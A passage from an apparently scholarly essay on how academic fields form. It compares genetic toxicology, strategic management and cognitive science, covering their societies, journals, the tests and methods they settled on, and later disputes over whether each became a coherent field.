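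Geneticists nevertheless kept control of the subject. In 1970 some council members wanted to include cancer and birth defects, and others objected that this "might dilute the genetic thrust" of the society. The council repeatedly put off the decision. Frickel calls the result an "interdiscipline". In his view, its founders wanted a place where several disciplines could work on one problem, and keeping other disciplines out would have defeated that purpose. He therefore does not see it as a discipline that failed to develop.

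The drawback of this openness was that genetic toxicology had no university departments, so the society and the federal laboratories trained people through short workshops and postdoctoral posts. By Whitley's definition it was barely a field, since most members still depended on other geneticists or toxicologists for their careers. Cybernetics had dispersed in a similar position, but genetic toxicology gained a legal demand for its work, which cybernetics never had. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made mutation tests part of the US government's requirements for new chemicals, so companies needed people who could do them.

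Frickel's book persuaded at least one toxicologist. In *Chemical consequences*, a review in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Allen (2005) accepted that scientific knowledge could not have founded the field without pressure from society, and praised Frickel's account of the later turn towards cancer. Allen thought the style and data might appeal more to sociologists than to scientists. The one-page review doesn't question the word "movement", which is the weakest part of the argument. Frickel admits that the founders behaved much like other people who build disciplines, and that many of them would not recognise themselves as activists. They therefore differ from ordinary founders mostly in their motives. Frickel has good evidence of these motives in speeches and letters, but his counts of conferences and papers can't measure them.

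### One field, several names

The founders used different names for the field with different audiences. Around 1970, according to Frickel, geneticists tended to say "genetic toxicology" to toxicologists and pharmacologists, "environmental mutagenesis" to federal administrators, and "mutation research" or an older term to each other. The word "environmental" was partly a matter of fashion, and one scientist told Frickel that it was "one of those trendy words".

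"Genetic toxicology" gradually became the usual name for the field. The section that *Mutation Research* started in 1973 had "Environmental Mutagenesis" in its title, but the sections it started in 1975 and 1976 both had "Genetic Toxicology". The name suited the steady work of testing chemicals for regulators that followed the 1976 law. By the mid-1980s "environmental" had also become politically awkward, and some researchers wanted to drop it. But some geneticists reserved "mutation research" for fundamental experiments and used "genetic toxicology" for routine testing, which several of them did not consider real science.

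The society changed its name much later and in a different direction. By 2022, when the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences published *Sam Wilson honored at annual mutagenesis conference*, it was the Environmental Mutagenesis and Genomics Society (EMGS). The most likely reason is that members' research had moved on. EMGS's *Society Information* describes an initial focus on mutations in germ cells (eggs and sperm), which soon widened to all areas of mutagenesis. Talks at the society's meetings were mostly about testing in the 1970s, but by 2004 more of them covered DNA repair and genome sequencing. The new name keeps the word that some members had wanted to drop and avoids "genetic toxicology", so the society probably didn't want people to think it was only about testing. Its European sister society, founded in 1970 as the European Environmental Mutagen Society, has made the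 same change and is now the EEMGS.

### How the field settled on its tests

The law called for tests before researchers had agreed on which ones to use. Researchers developed about 200 test systems between 1971 and 1986. In 1975 a committee of the society compared the main candidates in *Science*. Some of its figures, which Frickel reproduces, appear below.

| Test | Time to run | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
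| *Salmonella* bacteria with liver extract | 2–3 days | Very low |
| Bacteria or yeast placed in a live animal | 2–7 days | Low to moderate |
| Cultured mammalian cells | 2–5 weeks | Moderate to high |
| Fruit flies | 2–7 weeks | Moderate |
| Mutations at chosen genes in mice | 2–3 months | High to very high |

Mice resemble people more closely than bacteria do, but nobody could afford to test thousands of chemicals on mice. The *Salmonella* test, which the Berkeley biochemist Bruce Ames developed in the early 1970s, became the most widely used compromise. It detects mutations that repair a defective gene.

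The laboratory starts with a strain of *Salmonella* that has a defect in one of the genes for making histidine, a nutrient the bacteria need to grow. A technician mixes the bacteria with the test chemical and an extract of rat liver. Some chemicals become mutagens only after the body's enzymes alter them, and the extract supplies these enzymes, most of which bacteria lack. The technician then spreads the mixture on a plate with a trace of histidine, enough for the bacteria to divide a few times but not enough to form visible colonies. After about two days in a warm incubator, the only bacteria still growing are those in which a new mutation has restored the ability to make histidine. Each of these has produced a visible colony, which the technician can count.

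A few bacteria recover this ability by chance, so the laboratory also counts colonies on plates without the chemical. If those plates have about 25 colonies each, and plates with rising doses have 50, 100 and 200, the chemical is a mutagen. The laboratory repeats the test without liver extract, and also with other strains because only certain kinds of mutation can reverse each strain's defect.

In 1973 Ames and his colleagues announced that "carcinogens are mutagens". This made their test far more valuable, because it now seemed able to predict in days what a cancer study in rats or mice takes two years to show. One limitation is that bacteria don't have chromosomes like ours, so the test reveals little about whether a chemical breaks human chromosomes. Government laboratories spent much of the next 15 or 20 years looking for the best combination of tests. In NIH's oral history *Shelby, Michael*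 (2004), Michael Shelby, who worked on this at NIEHS, said they finally "dropped back" to the Ames test and a few tests for chromosome damage in cultured cells and live mice. He added that the tests had never predicted cancer as well as people hoped.

### The cost of agreement

Once researchers had agreed on a few tests, governments could write them into rules. Hayashi (2022), in *Regulatory genotoxicity*, describes how Japan's workplace safety law became the forerunner of such rules by requiring the Ames test. From the 1980s the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines for the main tests. A regulator could then compare chemicals tested by different companies in different decades.

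The same agreement made the tests hard to replace. By 2015 most of the tests in regular use were more than 30 years old, although molecular biologists had since learned to sequence whole genomes. A regulator who adopts a new test can no longer easily compare its results with decades of earlier ones, and a company has little reason to pay for a test that no regulator requires.

The old tests produce too many false alarms, and *3S*, a 2018 review of toxicology, points out that these lead to unnecessary follow-up experiments on animals. Using several tests catches more kinds of damage but also produces more false alarms. If three independent tests each wrongly flag 10% of safe chemicals, about 27% of safe chemicals will fail at least one. The tests were also designed to give a yes or no answer, but regulators need to know how much of a chemical is dangerous. An expert group concluded in *High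 information content assays for genetic toxicology testing* that conventional testing had served the public well but was now too slow and revealed too little about how a chemical does its damage.

Reformers have tried to measure risk more precisely and to use fewer animals. In July 2014 HESI's *Workshop on Genetic Toxicology at the Crossroads* proposed moving from yes-or-no results to measuring effects at different doses, so that researchers could estimate the level below which a chemical has no detectable effect. (HESI, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, brings together scientists from companies, universities and governments.) The 2023 review *Genotoxicity assessment* recommends measuring genetic damage in the animals that companies already use for general toxicity studies, which is now technically feasible for several tests.

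The most radical proposal is to read the mutations directly from DNA. Ordinary sequencing machines make mistakes far more often than cells mutate, so error-corrected sequencing reads each DNA molecule many times and, in the most accurate versions, accepts a change only if it appears on both strands. It doesn't need a special bacterial gene, so it can work in almost any tissue. Salk and Kennedy made the case for it in *Next-Generation Genotoxicology* (2019), though their affiliations include a company that sells such sequencing. In *Utility of a next-generation framework for assessment of genomic damage* (2021), Nicolette, Luijten and colleagues, a group that included drug companies and government institutes, tried out a new testing framework on the drug etoposide.

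Rules have changed more slowly. Since 2016 the Toxic Substances Control Act, which first created a market for the old tests, has required regulators to reduce animal testing where reliable alternatives exist. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a plan to do the same for drugs. Yet *Error-corrected next-generation sequencing mutagenicity assays in human HepaRG cells*, a 2025 study of human liver cells, notes that the international guideline for drugs still didn't require any mutation test directly relevant to humans.

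### Absorbed into toxicology

Shelby had joined the Oak Ridge data centre as a graduate student and later moved to NIEHS. By 2004 he thought that genetic toxicology had "found its way into the fabric of toxicology", although its laboratories and budgets alone would have suggested that the field was dying. NIEHS no longer had a branch for the subject and sent its chemicals to contractors for testing. It had stopped paying for the data centre about five years earlier, and Oak Ridge was closing the last building of its old Biology Division.

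But the field did better at dealing with the hazard, which was its founders' aim. Three of Crow's four requests were met within about a decade: the registry, the new tests and the legal requirement to use them. Allen wrote in 2005 that genetic tests were a standard part of approving drugs and animal health products, and that regulators also used them to judge pesticides. Even toxicologists who had never heard of the Environmental Mutagen Society were doing what it had asked for. A separate discipline with its own departments might have kept more people employed without protecting anyone better.

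Toxicology absorbed only part of the subject. The founders had feared damage that parents pass to their children. After 1973 most of the attention went to mutations outside the reproductive cells, which can cause cancer but are not inherited. Muller anticipated this in 1950, when he complained to Lederberg that mutation research had to be "a tail to the cancer kite" because cancer funds paid for it. Lederberg thought the link with cancer was probably the turning point for the field, because cancer is a danger that living people can see. The link can't explain the founding, since the society already had over 450 members three years before Ames's announcement, but it probably explains much of the later support.

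*Reflections on the Origins and Evolution of Genetic Toxicology*, written for the society's fortieth anniversary, described the field as a subspecialty of toxicology. It also revisited the founders' main aim of measuring the hereditary risk to human populations, and called for a thorough reappraisal of the field's methods and priorities.

The field began turning to cancer in the 1970s, when it was growing fastest and had the most control over its own affairs. Absorption was therefore not the main cause, and independence did not protect the field from funders' preferences. Absorption may have done more harm to the tests, because once a method becomes routine, contractors are paid to run it and few people are paid to replace it. Some of the strongest advocates of sequencing have come from cancer medicine and pathology.

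It is harder to say whether the hazard itself has shrunk. Ames, whose test did much to raise the alarm, later argued that natural mutagens matter more than people think and synthetic chemicals less, while Samuel Epstein, another early member of the society, spent decades blaming pollution for cancer. Crow's fourth request, the monitoring of human populations, could have settled the question for inherited damage, but he had warned that it would be difficult and expensive, and very little was ever done.

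## Strategic management: a field that changed its name and won a place in universities

Strategic management, the study of how firms compete and how their executives choose a direction, began as a compulsory course called "business policy". American business schools had long taught it near the end of a degree so that students would combine what they had learned about marketing, finance and production. The class read a case describing a real company's difficulties and argued about what its general manager should do. Many of the teachers came from other departments or had retired from business, and few did research on the subject.

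Business schools then began to expect research from these teachers. *Two Cheers for Academic Strategy Research* (Whittington, Hautz and Pandza, 2024) traces the change to the Ford and Carnegie reports of 1959, which proposed that business schools stop acting as trade schools and employ scholars who also taught, as the other social sciences did. The Ford report also recommended a final course in business policy, and at the end of the 1960s the body that accredits American business schools began to require one. Business policy teachers now had a guaranteed class, but they increasingly needed to publish and had few obvious places to do so.

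Hambrick and Chen start their history in March 1970, when ten professors of business policy met in Chicago. In 1971 the Academy of Management, the main association of management scholars, launched a division for the subject. In 1977 Dan Schendel and Charles Hofer ran a conference in Pittsburgh on where the subject should go, and in 1979 they published the papers as *Strategic Management: A New View of Business Policy and Planning*. Schendel then became the first editor of the *Strategic Management Journal*, which began in 1980. The Strategic Management Society (2024) dates its first meeting to 1981, in London, and its incorporation to 1983. Hambrick and Chen date the society to 1980, but by the society's own dates the journal came first.

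By 1990 almost a third of the Academy's members belonged to the division. Members can join more than one division, so this doesn't mean that a third of management scholars specialised in strategy. The division's share of members is still a better measure of its success than the number of people in it. American universities awarded about three times as many master's degrees in business in 1990–91 as they had twenty years earlier, and nearly every kind of management scholar benefited from that. A rising share means that strategy grew faster than other management fields.

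Growth continued after 1990. Whittington and colleagues count 78 members on the journal's editorial board in 1980, 108 in 1990 and 430 by 2024. The Strategic Management Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives its membership as 2,477 people from 75 countries. The society now publishes three journals.

### What the name, the journal and economics contributed

The Chicago meeting, the division, the Pittsburgh conference and the society all belong to mobilisation, one of the three parts of Hambrick and Chen's model (the others are differentiation and legitimacy). They brought together people who had each been the only business policy teacher at their school, or one of two.

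The new name helped distinguish the field. "Strategic management" sounded like a subject for research, whereas "business policy" was the title of a course, and a professor who said she worked on it might have meant that she taught it. The new name also came with the claim that the older departments each studied one function of a company and nobody studied the company as a whole, which those departments found hard to answer.

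Consultants also used the term "strategic management". Igor Ansoff, a former corporate planner at the aircraft maker Lockheed who had become an academic, had already described three eras of planning, the last of which was strategic management. In 1978 Fred Gluck and colleagues at the consulting firm McKinsey turned this into a four-stage scheme in which companies progress from financial planning to forecasting, then to planning that considers competitors and customers, and finally to strategic management. The *Harvard Business Review* printed a version in 1980. Managers were therefore hearing the name from consultants at about the time that academics put it on a journal, and the consultants probably did more to spread it among managers. The name also connected the new field with work that companies would pay for, which probably helped its standing with business school deans.

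It is less clear that the field needed the new name to grow. The Academy's division kept "business policy" in its title until the 2010s and recruited almost a third of the Academy's members under that title. By then the title also included "strategy", so the case shows only that the field could grow without dropping the old name completely.

The *Strategic Management Journal* gave strategy scholars a place to have their work judged by others in their field. Before 1980 they mostly had to satisfy the editors of general management journals. The new journal could also publish ideas that did not yet have many readers. In 1984 it printed an article by Birger Wernerfelt, who argued that firms earn lasting profits from resources that their rivals can't easily copy. Few people cited the article for several years, but it later became one of the most influential in the field.

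Strategic management gained much of its legitimacy from economics. Economists who studied industries had long asked why some of them stay unusually profitable, mainly because they wanted governments to do something about it. Michael Porter, a Harvard professor with a doctorate in economics, asked instead how a firm could find or create such a profitable position in his 1980 book *Competitive Strategy*. His "five forces" are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new ones, the threat of substitute products, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers. Where all five are strong, firms struggle to make much money. Strategy scholars adopted the economists' theories and statistical methods, and analysed data on hundreds of companies, whereas their teachers had discussed one company at a time.

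Borrowing so much created the conflict between legitimacy and differentiation that Hambrick and Chen describe. If a firm's profits depended mostly on its industry, economists could explain them without any help from strategy scholars. In 1991 Richard Rumelt published a test of this in the *Strategic Management Journal*. He used four years of data on the separate businesses, or "business units", that large American manufacturers owned, and treated each unit's return on its assets in a given year as a sum:

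return = overall average + industry + industry in that year + parent company + business unit + remainder

The "industry" term is the same for all units in an industry, and the "business unit" term is whatever keeps one unit's returns above or below the others' year after year. Rumelt estimated how much of the total variation in returns came from each term. In one of his two samples, stable differences between industries accounted for about 8% of the variation, stable differences between business units for about 46%, and the parent company for about 1%.

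This was good news for a field that studies individual firms, and it came from methods that economists respected. But the "business unit" term covers everything lasting about a unit, including a lucky location or an old patent, so the 46% does not measure how much strategy matters. In 1997 Anita McGahan and Porter repeated the exercise in the same journal with data from more sectors and found a larger role for industry, at about 19%, against 32% for the individual business. By then researchers were using the same method to disagree about the same question, a kind of intellectual consolidation that cybernetics never reached.

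### Two neighbours that did less well

Hambrick and Chen compared strategic management with two other areas of business research that wanted a place in the university. One was international business, the study of firms that operate across borders. Its scholars founded a society in 1959 and the *Journal of International Business Studies* in 1970, ten years before strategists had either a society or a journal. Hambrick and Chen nevertheless judged that other fields had largely reabsorbed international business.

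A likely reason is that international business's claim to be distinct weakened over time. When few companies operated abroad, marketing and finance professors could leave foreign business to specialists. Once most large companies did, every business field had to study it. The Strategic Management Society now has an interest group on global strategy and a *Global Strategy Journal*, which received a record 397 submissions in 2025 and published 16 articles. International business still has its own society and respected journal, even though other fields have taken over much of its subject.

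"Social issues in management" covers business ethics, companies' social responsibilities and their dealings with governments. Like business policy, it had a division in the Academy of Management from the early 1970s, but it stayed small, so having a division can't explain the difference. The compulsory course may be part of the explanation, because it gave business policy a supply of teaching posts before its members had done much to earn them. Economics may be another part, because it was easier to borrow methods for explaining profits than for deciding what a company owes the public.

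Both explanations are guesses from comparing three cases, which Hambrick and Chen chose knowing how each had turned out. They were also strategy scholars writing about their own field's success.

Barry Mitnick, a management scholar at the University of Pittsburgh, objected in 2019 that they had made errors in their assessment of social issues in management. His more basic objection was that their model describes how a field condenses and then promotes itself, but cannot determine whether a field exists. To determine that, he drew eleven features that a true field should have from Whitley's definition of a field as an organisation built on reputation. Whitley had stated some of these features and only implied others.

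Mitnick applied the eleven features to three areas within social issues in management: corporate social responsibility, stakeholder theory (the view that managers should consider everyone affected by a company, as well as its owners) and corporate political activity. He concluded that none was technically a field. Mitnick has spent much of his career on corporate political activity, so he had no obvious reason to deny that it was one.

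Mitnick's verdict resembles that of Hambrick and Chen, who also thought that social issues in management had not succeeded, but it rests on a different test. An area might satisfy Whitley's definition in a few universities and still be tiny. Mitnick's test is better for deciding whether a group is a field, while Hambrick and Chen's model better explains how the group got its academic posts. But eleven features are a lot to ask of a young area, and a strict enough checklist would exclude many groups that people usually call fields.

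Strategic management looks much more like a field by Whitley's standard. Its members referee each other's papers and help decide who gets tenure (a permanent post). Their approval is also hard to get. In 2025 the *Strategic Management Journal* received a record 1,980 submissions and published 101 articles.

### A fragmented field with a shared definition

Strategy scholars have often complained that their field is fragmented. Some draw on economics and others on sociology or psychology, and the society's twelve interest groups range from corporate strategy to "behavioral strategy". Jeffrey Pfeffer, an organisation theorist, warned in 1993 that management research as a whole would suffer unless it reached more consensus. Rajiv Nag, Hambrick and Chen were puzzled that strategic management seemed to be thriving without it.

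A 2007 survey in the *Strategic Management Journal* tested whether strategy scholars agreed about their field more than they realised. The researchers began by asking scholars to rate abstracts rather than to define the field. The abstracts, several hundred in all, came from management journals, and the scholars rated how clearly each one was or was not about strategic management. The researchers then used a computer to compare the words in high-scoring and low-scoring abstracts. Words that were much more common in the high-scoring group made up the field's distinctive vocabulary.

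Nag, Hambrick and Chen sorted these words into six groups and combined them into a one-sentence definition, in which strategic management deals with the major initiatives, planned or unplanned, that general managers take on behalf of owners, using resources to improve the performance of firms in their external environments. They also asked scholars who worked on the border between strategy and neighbouring fields, such as economics, sociology and marketing, to define strategic management in their own words, and these definitions contained much the same elements.

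The scholars rated abstracts without knowing what definition the method would produce, so they could not give the answer they thought they ought to give. People who disagree about theory can still recognise the same articles as belonging to their subject.

However, the scholars agreed only on a subject. The six elements leave open whether profits come from a firm's industry or its resources, and what evidence would settle the matter. A definition this broad would include nearly everyone already in the field, and the survey reached only people in it. The survey also took place more than thirty years after the Chicago meeting. Nag, Hambrick and Chen suggested that the underlying agreement helped the field succeed by letting it attract many approaches without losing its identity. It is at least as likely that three decades of the same journal, conference and course taught people to recognise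 the same articles.

### Did the field lose touch with managers?

Schendel, who had done more than almost anyone to build the subject's academic institutions, came to think that its research had strayed from its main purpose of helping people manage organisations well. He made this case with two colleagues in *Has Strategic Management Research Lost Its Way?* (Drnevich, Mahoney and Schendel, 2020), published in the first issue of the *Strategic Management Review*. They argue that the field's best work came from scholars who started with a real problem and developed a theory to deal with it, whereas many researchers now start with a theory and look for somewhere to apply it. They warn that irrelevance "threatens our field's very legitimacy".

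They wanted doctoral students to begin with real events and problems. They also wanted universities to base tenure decisions less on articles in top journals and more on books and outside grants. They thought leading journals should include a practitioner among each paper's reviewers.

Whittington and colleagues collect much of the evidence that managers and researchers have moved apart, although they disagree with that diagnosis. Ten of the 78 people on the *Strategic Management Journal*'s first editorial board were practitioners. A decade later the board had none, and it has none among its 430 members today. In a 1995 survey, 6% of chief executives said they read the journal at least occasionally, and two thirds had never heard of it. In a 2023 count, only 160 of the society's 2,900 members described themselves as executives or consultants. Between 1980 and 2009, the journal and practitioner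 magazines such as the *Harvard Business Review* became less likely to cite each other.

The disappearance of practitioners from the board is what we would expect from Whitley's definition, because executives don't need a reputation among strategy professors. But the field's independence can't be the whole explanation, because business schools had all been following the advice of 1959, and general management journals also moved away from practitioners. One study that Whittington and colleagues cite found that the proportion of articles in *Administrative Science Quarterly* with advice a manager could act on fell from over 60% to under 20% between the 1960s and 2010.

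Whittington and colleagues reply that the distance has done less harm than critics suppose. They started from a list of 81 widely used strategy frameworks, such as Porter's five forces, dating from 1958 to 2013. The Boston Consulting Group had compiled the list from publications and from interviews with academics and executives, and Pankaj Ghemawat, an economist at New York University's business school, had lightly revised it. For each framework, Whittington and colleagues looked up who had first published it and that person's job at the time.

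| Who first published the framework | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 52 | 64.2% |
| Consultants | 23 | 28.4% |
| Other businesses | 5 | 6.2% |
| Business media | 1 | 1.2% |

Academics led the largest share of frameworks in each of the study's five periods, and their share was highest in the last, from 2000 to 2013. Of the 29 frameworks that academics did not lead, 18 drew on academic research. McKinsey's "7S" model, a checklist of seven features of an organisation that need to fit together, came out of a two-day retreat in 1980 attended by two consultants and two business school professors. More often, in 13 of the 18 cases, consultants or managers took an idea that a professor had already published and made it usable.

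The results are provisional, since the paper is a working draft and in a few cases Whittington and colleagues have already found earlier originators than the list names. One strength of the list is that it comes from a consulting firm, which had no reason to exaggerate what professors had done. But another list of 88 strategy tools, drawn from leading journals, shares only eleven entries with it, so a different list might change the percentages a good deal.

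Even if the percentages are right, they don't directly address Drnevich and colleagues' complaint about the typical article, because the study counts the greatest successes. A few dozen unusual people could have produced about fifty good ideas in 55 years while thousands of other papers helped nobody outside the university. Whittington and colleagues note that many of the originators, like Ansoff, had worked both inside and outside universities. The data also stop in 2013, and ideas published after that may not have had time to spread.

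The figures are also weak evidence that consolidation helped. Academics already led in the earliest period, before the field had a journal or its present name. The study also counts business school academics of every kind, including some who were not strategy scholars. Robert Kaplan, who shares credit for one of the frameworks with a consultant, was an accounting professor. The critics' evidence has a similar weakness. According to Whittington and colleagues, it consists mainly of a few admired older works by Alfred Chandler, Edith Penrose and Oliver Williamson. Chandler was a historian and the other two were economists, and all three did this work before strategic management had its own journal. Comparing the best research of one generation with the average of the next also makes almost any field appear to have declined.

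Whittington, who was the society's president-elect in 2025, has a stake in the answer, as Schendel did. The society has in any case acted on the complaint by making work with practitioners one of its three priorities, and 47 practitioners spoke at its 2025 conference in San Francisco, nearly twice as many as the year before. But these talks don't affect anyone's promotion, and Drnevich and colleagues mostly proposed reforms to promotion and refereeing.

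## Cognitive science: a society and a journal without a common theory

Strategy scholars agree on which articles belong to their field but disagree about its theory. Cognitive science, the study of how minds work, began more ambitiously, with a name in the singular and the guiding idea that thinking is a kind of computation. That idea was meant to let psychologists, linguists and programmers work on one problem together. Cognitive scientists have had their own journal since 1977 and their own society since 1979, but they still disagree about whether they have a single science.

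The idea was a reaction against behaviourism, which dominated American experimental psychology for much of the early twentieth century. Behaviourists thought psychologists should study only what people and animals visibly do, because so little was known about what happens inside them. In the 1950s, Noam Chomsky's theories of grammar and Newell and Simon's programs gave researchers precise ways to describe hidden mental steps. Many people date cognitive science to a symposium at MIT on 11 September 1956, according to *The cognitive (r)evolution* (Carollo, Fong and colleagues, 2025). McCarthy's Dartmouth project had taken place that summer.

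The journal and the society came two decades later. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, recounts that two psychologists, Allan Collins and Donald Norman, and two AI researchers, Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, founded the journal *Cognitive Science*. Collins, Norman and Schank then incorporated the Cognitive Science Society. Collins explained in the first issue that existing journals were "fragmented along old disciplinary lines", so people who approached the same problem from different disciplines had nowhere to talk to each other. He warned that the editors would probably reject work that belonged to only one established discipline, and programs that shed no light on human thought, however good they were.

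The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York charity, put millions of dollars into cognitive science from the late 1970s. In 1978 a committee told the foundation's advisers that researchers in the field shared one objective, to discover "the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain carries them out. The committee drew the field as a hexagon, with psychology, artificial intelligence, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology at the corners and lines marking strong or weak ties between them. A reader could take the hexagon as a plan for one science or as a picture of six disciplines whose researchers talk to each other.

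### Four measures of the field

In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) examined whether the disciplines had merged. Rafael Núñez was criticising his own field, since he worked in the department at the University of California, San Diego, that Norman had helped to start. The team looked at where authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* worked, which journals it cited and was cited by, where the staff of cognitive science departments had trained, and what undergraduates had to study.

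The journal had published 1,020 articles since 2000. More than half of their authors' affiliations were in psychology, 8.5% in computer science, 7% in neuroscience, 3% in philosophy and 1% in anthropology. Fewer than one in ten were in a department or programme of cognitive science. This last figure matters most under Whitley's definition of a field, because it means that most people who publish in the main journal of cognitive science depend on some other field for their jobs.

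The citations the team analysed for 2000, 2007 and 2014 looked much the same. Psychology journals dominated in all three years, few neuroscience journals appeared, and no anthropology or philosophy journals did. Over the period the number of journals in the network fell by 23%, and computer science journals dropped out. Loet Leydesdorff and Robert Goldstone's *Interdisciplinarity at the journal and specialty level* (2014) had already found this pattern in three decades of references. Authors in *Cognitive Science* built an interdisciplinary space in the 1980s and developed it in the 1990s, then moved back towards cognitive psychology.

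Departments differed widely in whom they employed. Psychologists were best represented at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, linguists at Johns Hopkins and neuroscientists at the Central European University. None of the staff had trained in anthropology. Núñez and colleagues found "a striking lack of curricular consensus" among undergraduate programmes in North America, none of which required a course in anthropology. They asked what an employer should expect a cognitive science graduate to know. AI, by contrast, was part of computer science's model curriculum from 1968, and strategic management began with a course required of every business student.

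Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had begun as a multidisciplinary project and "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field", and that psychology had largely absorbed it. They explained the failure using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes. In a successful programme, he argued, members don't question a "hard core" of assumptions, and when a prediction fails they adjust a "protective belt" of lesser hypotheses instead. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, for example, astronomers kept Newton's laws and guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune. The hard core of cognitive science was the assumption that cognition is computation. Some researchers attacked it by arguing that thinking depends on the body, or that it happens partly in the surroundings. Núñez and colleagues thought the field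 had never built a belt strong enough to protect the core, and they called the result a "degenerating" programme.

The term doesn't quite fit, because Lakatos meant programmes whose defenders save the core with one excuse after another, whereas cognitive scientists attacked their own core in public. But they did lose their common assumption. A 2024 New Savanna blog post, *What happened to cognitive science?*, reprints the end of the article and adds that literary critics who took up cognitive science have kept the name but dropped any reference to computation.

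### Whether the founders wanted one science

*Topics in Cognitive Science*, the society's second journal, published eleven commentaries on the article. Several disputed the premise that cognitive scientists had ever tried to become one discipline. Gentner, a psychologist, wrote to two of the founders to ask whether that had been the aim. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. He could not imagine one theory that covered both nerve cells and metaphor, and he didn't think physics or biology had a single view either. Collins said that he and his colleagues had thought AI, psychology and computational linguistics were dealing with related issues, and that it would be good to have a journal about their interactions.

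Both men were answering more than forty years later, and Gentner had sent them the critical article along with the question. Collins's first editorial fits what he remembered, though, since in it he asked for a place to talk and did not mention a common theory. In *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, Cooper (2019) likewise argues that many early researchers never intended a unified field. He adds that Lakatos's test is the wrong one for an entire discipline, and he is probably right, because a discipline usually contains many research programmes.

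Some of the other critics accepted the premise. In *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (2019), Bender assumed that the founders wanted a single, well-integrated science of the mind. Robert French argued in *Missing the Forest for the Trees* (2019) that the field was "alive and well" but had not followed the path its founders expected. The Cognitive Science Society's mission still covers both views, promoting cognitive science "as a discipline" and fostering exchange among researchers in seven areas. The founders probably never settled whether they wanted one discipline or an exchange among several, and a singular name let people with either view join.

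The founders' intentions matter less than the commentaries suggest. If nobody planned a common curriculum, Núñez and colleagues are wrong to call its absence a broken promise, but students choosing a degree still have no common curriculum to rely on.

### Problems with the measurements

Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, objected to the method behind the citation results. Hierarchical clustering starts with each journal in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the most similar citations until only one is left. The result is a tree in which every journal sits on a single branch. A good map would show a journal that exchanges half its citations with psychology and half with linguistics as a bridge between the two, but the tree has to put it on one side, usually psychology if most of its authors are psychologists. Schunn pointed out that maps of science,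 including one that covers 7.2 million papers, normally contain rings and cross-links, which this kind of clustering would miss because it can only find trees.

Schunn also saw in the same diagrams that the journals *Cognitive Science*, *Cognition* and, later, *Topics in Cognitive Science* formed an increasingly tight cluster, which moved away from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. Núñez and colleagues had not stressed this pattern, which is what one would expect of a field separating from its parent. But Schunn did not redo the analysis with a better method, and his objection affects only one of the four measures. He agreed that psychologists had always had the loudest voice.

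Schunn replied that psychology might fail the same curriculum test. Introductory physics and chemistry consist mostly of material more than a century old, which no school of thought disputes. But psychologists still argue about whether people forget because memories decay or because other memories interfere with them, a question that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments in 1880. This is a fair point about the standard, though Schunn did not measure how much psychology courses agree.

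A simpler flaw in the affiliation figures is that an author's department doesn't determine an article's content. Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, therefore read all 131 articles that *Cognitive Science* published in 2021 and noted which disciplines each one drew on. By his count, 18 articles (14%) used philosophy as well as psychology, although philosophers had supplied only 3% of affiliations since 2000. For AI, the figures were 20% of articles and 8.5% of affiliations. The article and affiliation figures cover different years, but ideas seem to have crossed between disciplines more often than authors' affiliations suggest.

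Coltheart's reading also gave Núñez and colleagues some support. He judged that 54 of the articles (41%) drew on only one discipline, the kind of work Collins had said the editors would probably reject. Every article drew on cognitive psychology. Coltheart, a psychologist himself, proposed replacing the hexagon with a wheel that has cognitive psychology at its hub. This conclusion follows partly from his definition, since he counts work as cognitive science only if it uses cognitive psychology. He was also the only reader, and he said others might get slightly different numbers.

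Bender looked at *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which publishes themed groups of articles. Of its 42 themes from 2009 to 2018, 13 involved anthropology in some way, and about 12% of the articles on these themes dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. She also showed that counting citations to a discipline's journals can miss much of its work. A 2008 article in *Cognitive Science* on how people in rural Madagascar understand death had 51 references, more than half of them anthropological. Anthropologists publish much of their work in books, and only two of these references were to articles in anthropology journals.

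Bender's count shows what editors can achieve by seeking out neglected work. The board of *Topics in Cognitive Science* invites such work, whereas *Cognitive Science* mostly chooses from submissions. The American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association about 10,000, so a journal that waits for submissions will receive far more from psychologists than from anthropologists. Bender conceded that the evidence on training and curricula was discouraging.

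Núñez and colleagues answered the commentaries in 2020 and conceded very little. They said the whole argument depended on the difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work, and that cognitive science had begun as a collection of collaborations and was still one. They repeated that the disciplines were out of balance, that there was no coherent conceptual core, and that departments didn't teach a consistent curriculum. Gentner accepted the first two points and thought the dominance of psychology was the real threat to the field. The remaining dispute is whether a field without a common theory has failed.

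### Studies since 2020

Later researchers have used larger samples, with mixed results. In *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community*, Oey, DeStefano and colleagues (2020) analysed 11,553 papers from the society's annual conferences between 2000 and 2019 and compared them with abstracts from a vision science conference. They mapped who had written together and used a program to sort the texts into 100 topics. Over the two decades, a growing share of the cognitive scientists belonged to one connected network of co-authors, and their topics overlapped more.

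Oey and colleagues also measured homophily, which here means the tendency to write with people who work on similar topics. Authors who worked on similar topics in one year were more likely to start writing together the next, but the effect was weaker in cognitive science than in vision science (a coefficient of 2.25, compared with 2.60). Pairs who had already written together were more likely to continue if their topics differed. They concluded that cognitive science had become more interdisciplinary.

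The study did not identify each author's discipline. If computer scientists had left and psychologists had replaced them, the authors' topics would also overlap more. The study therefore can't show whether the disciplines are merging or one is taking over.

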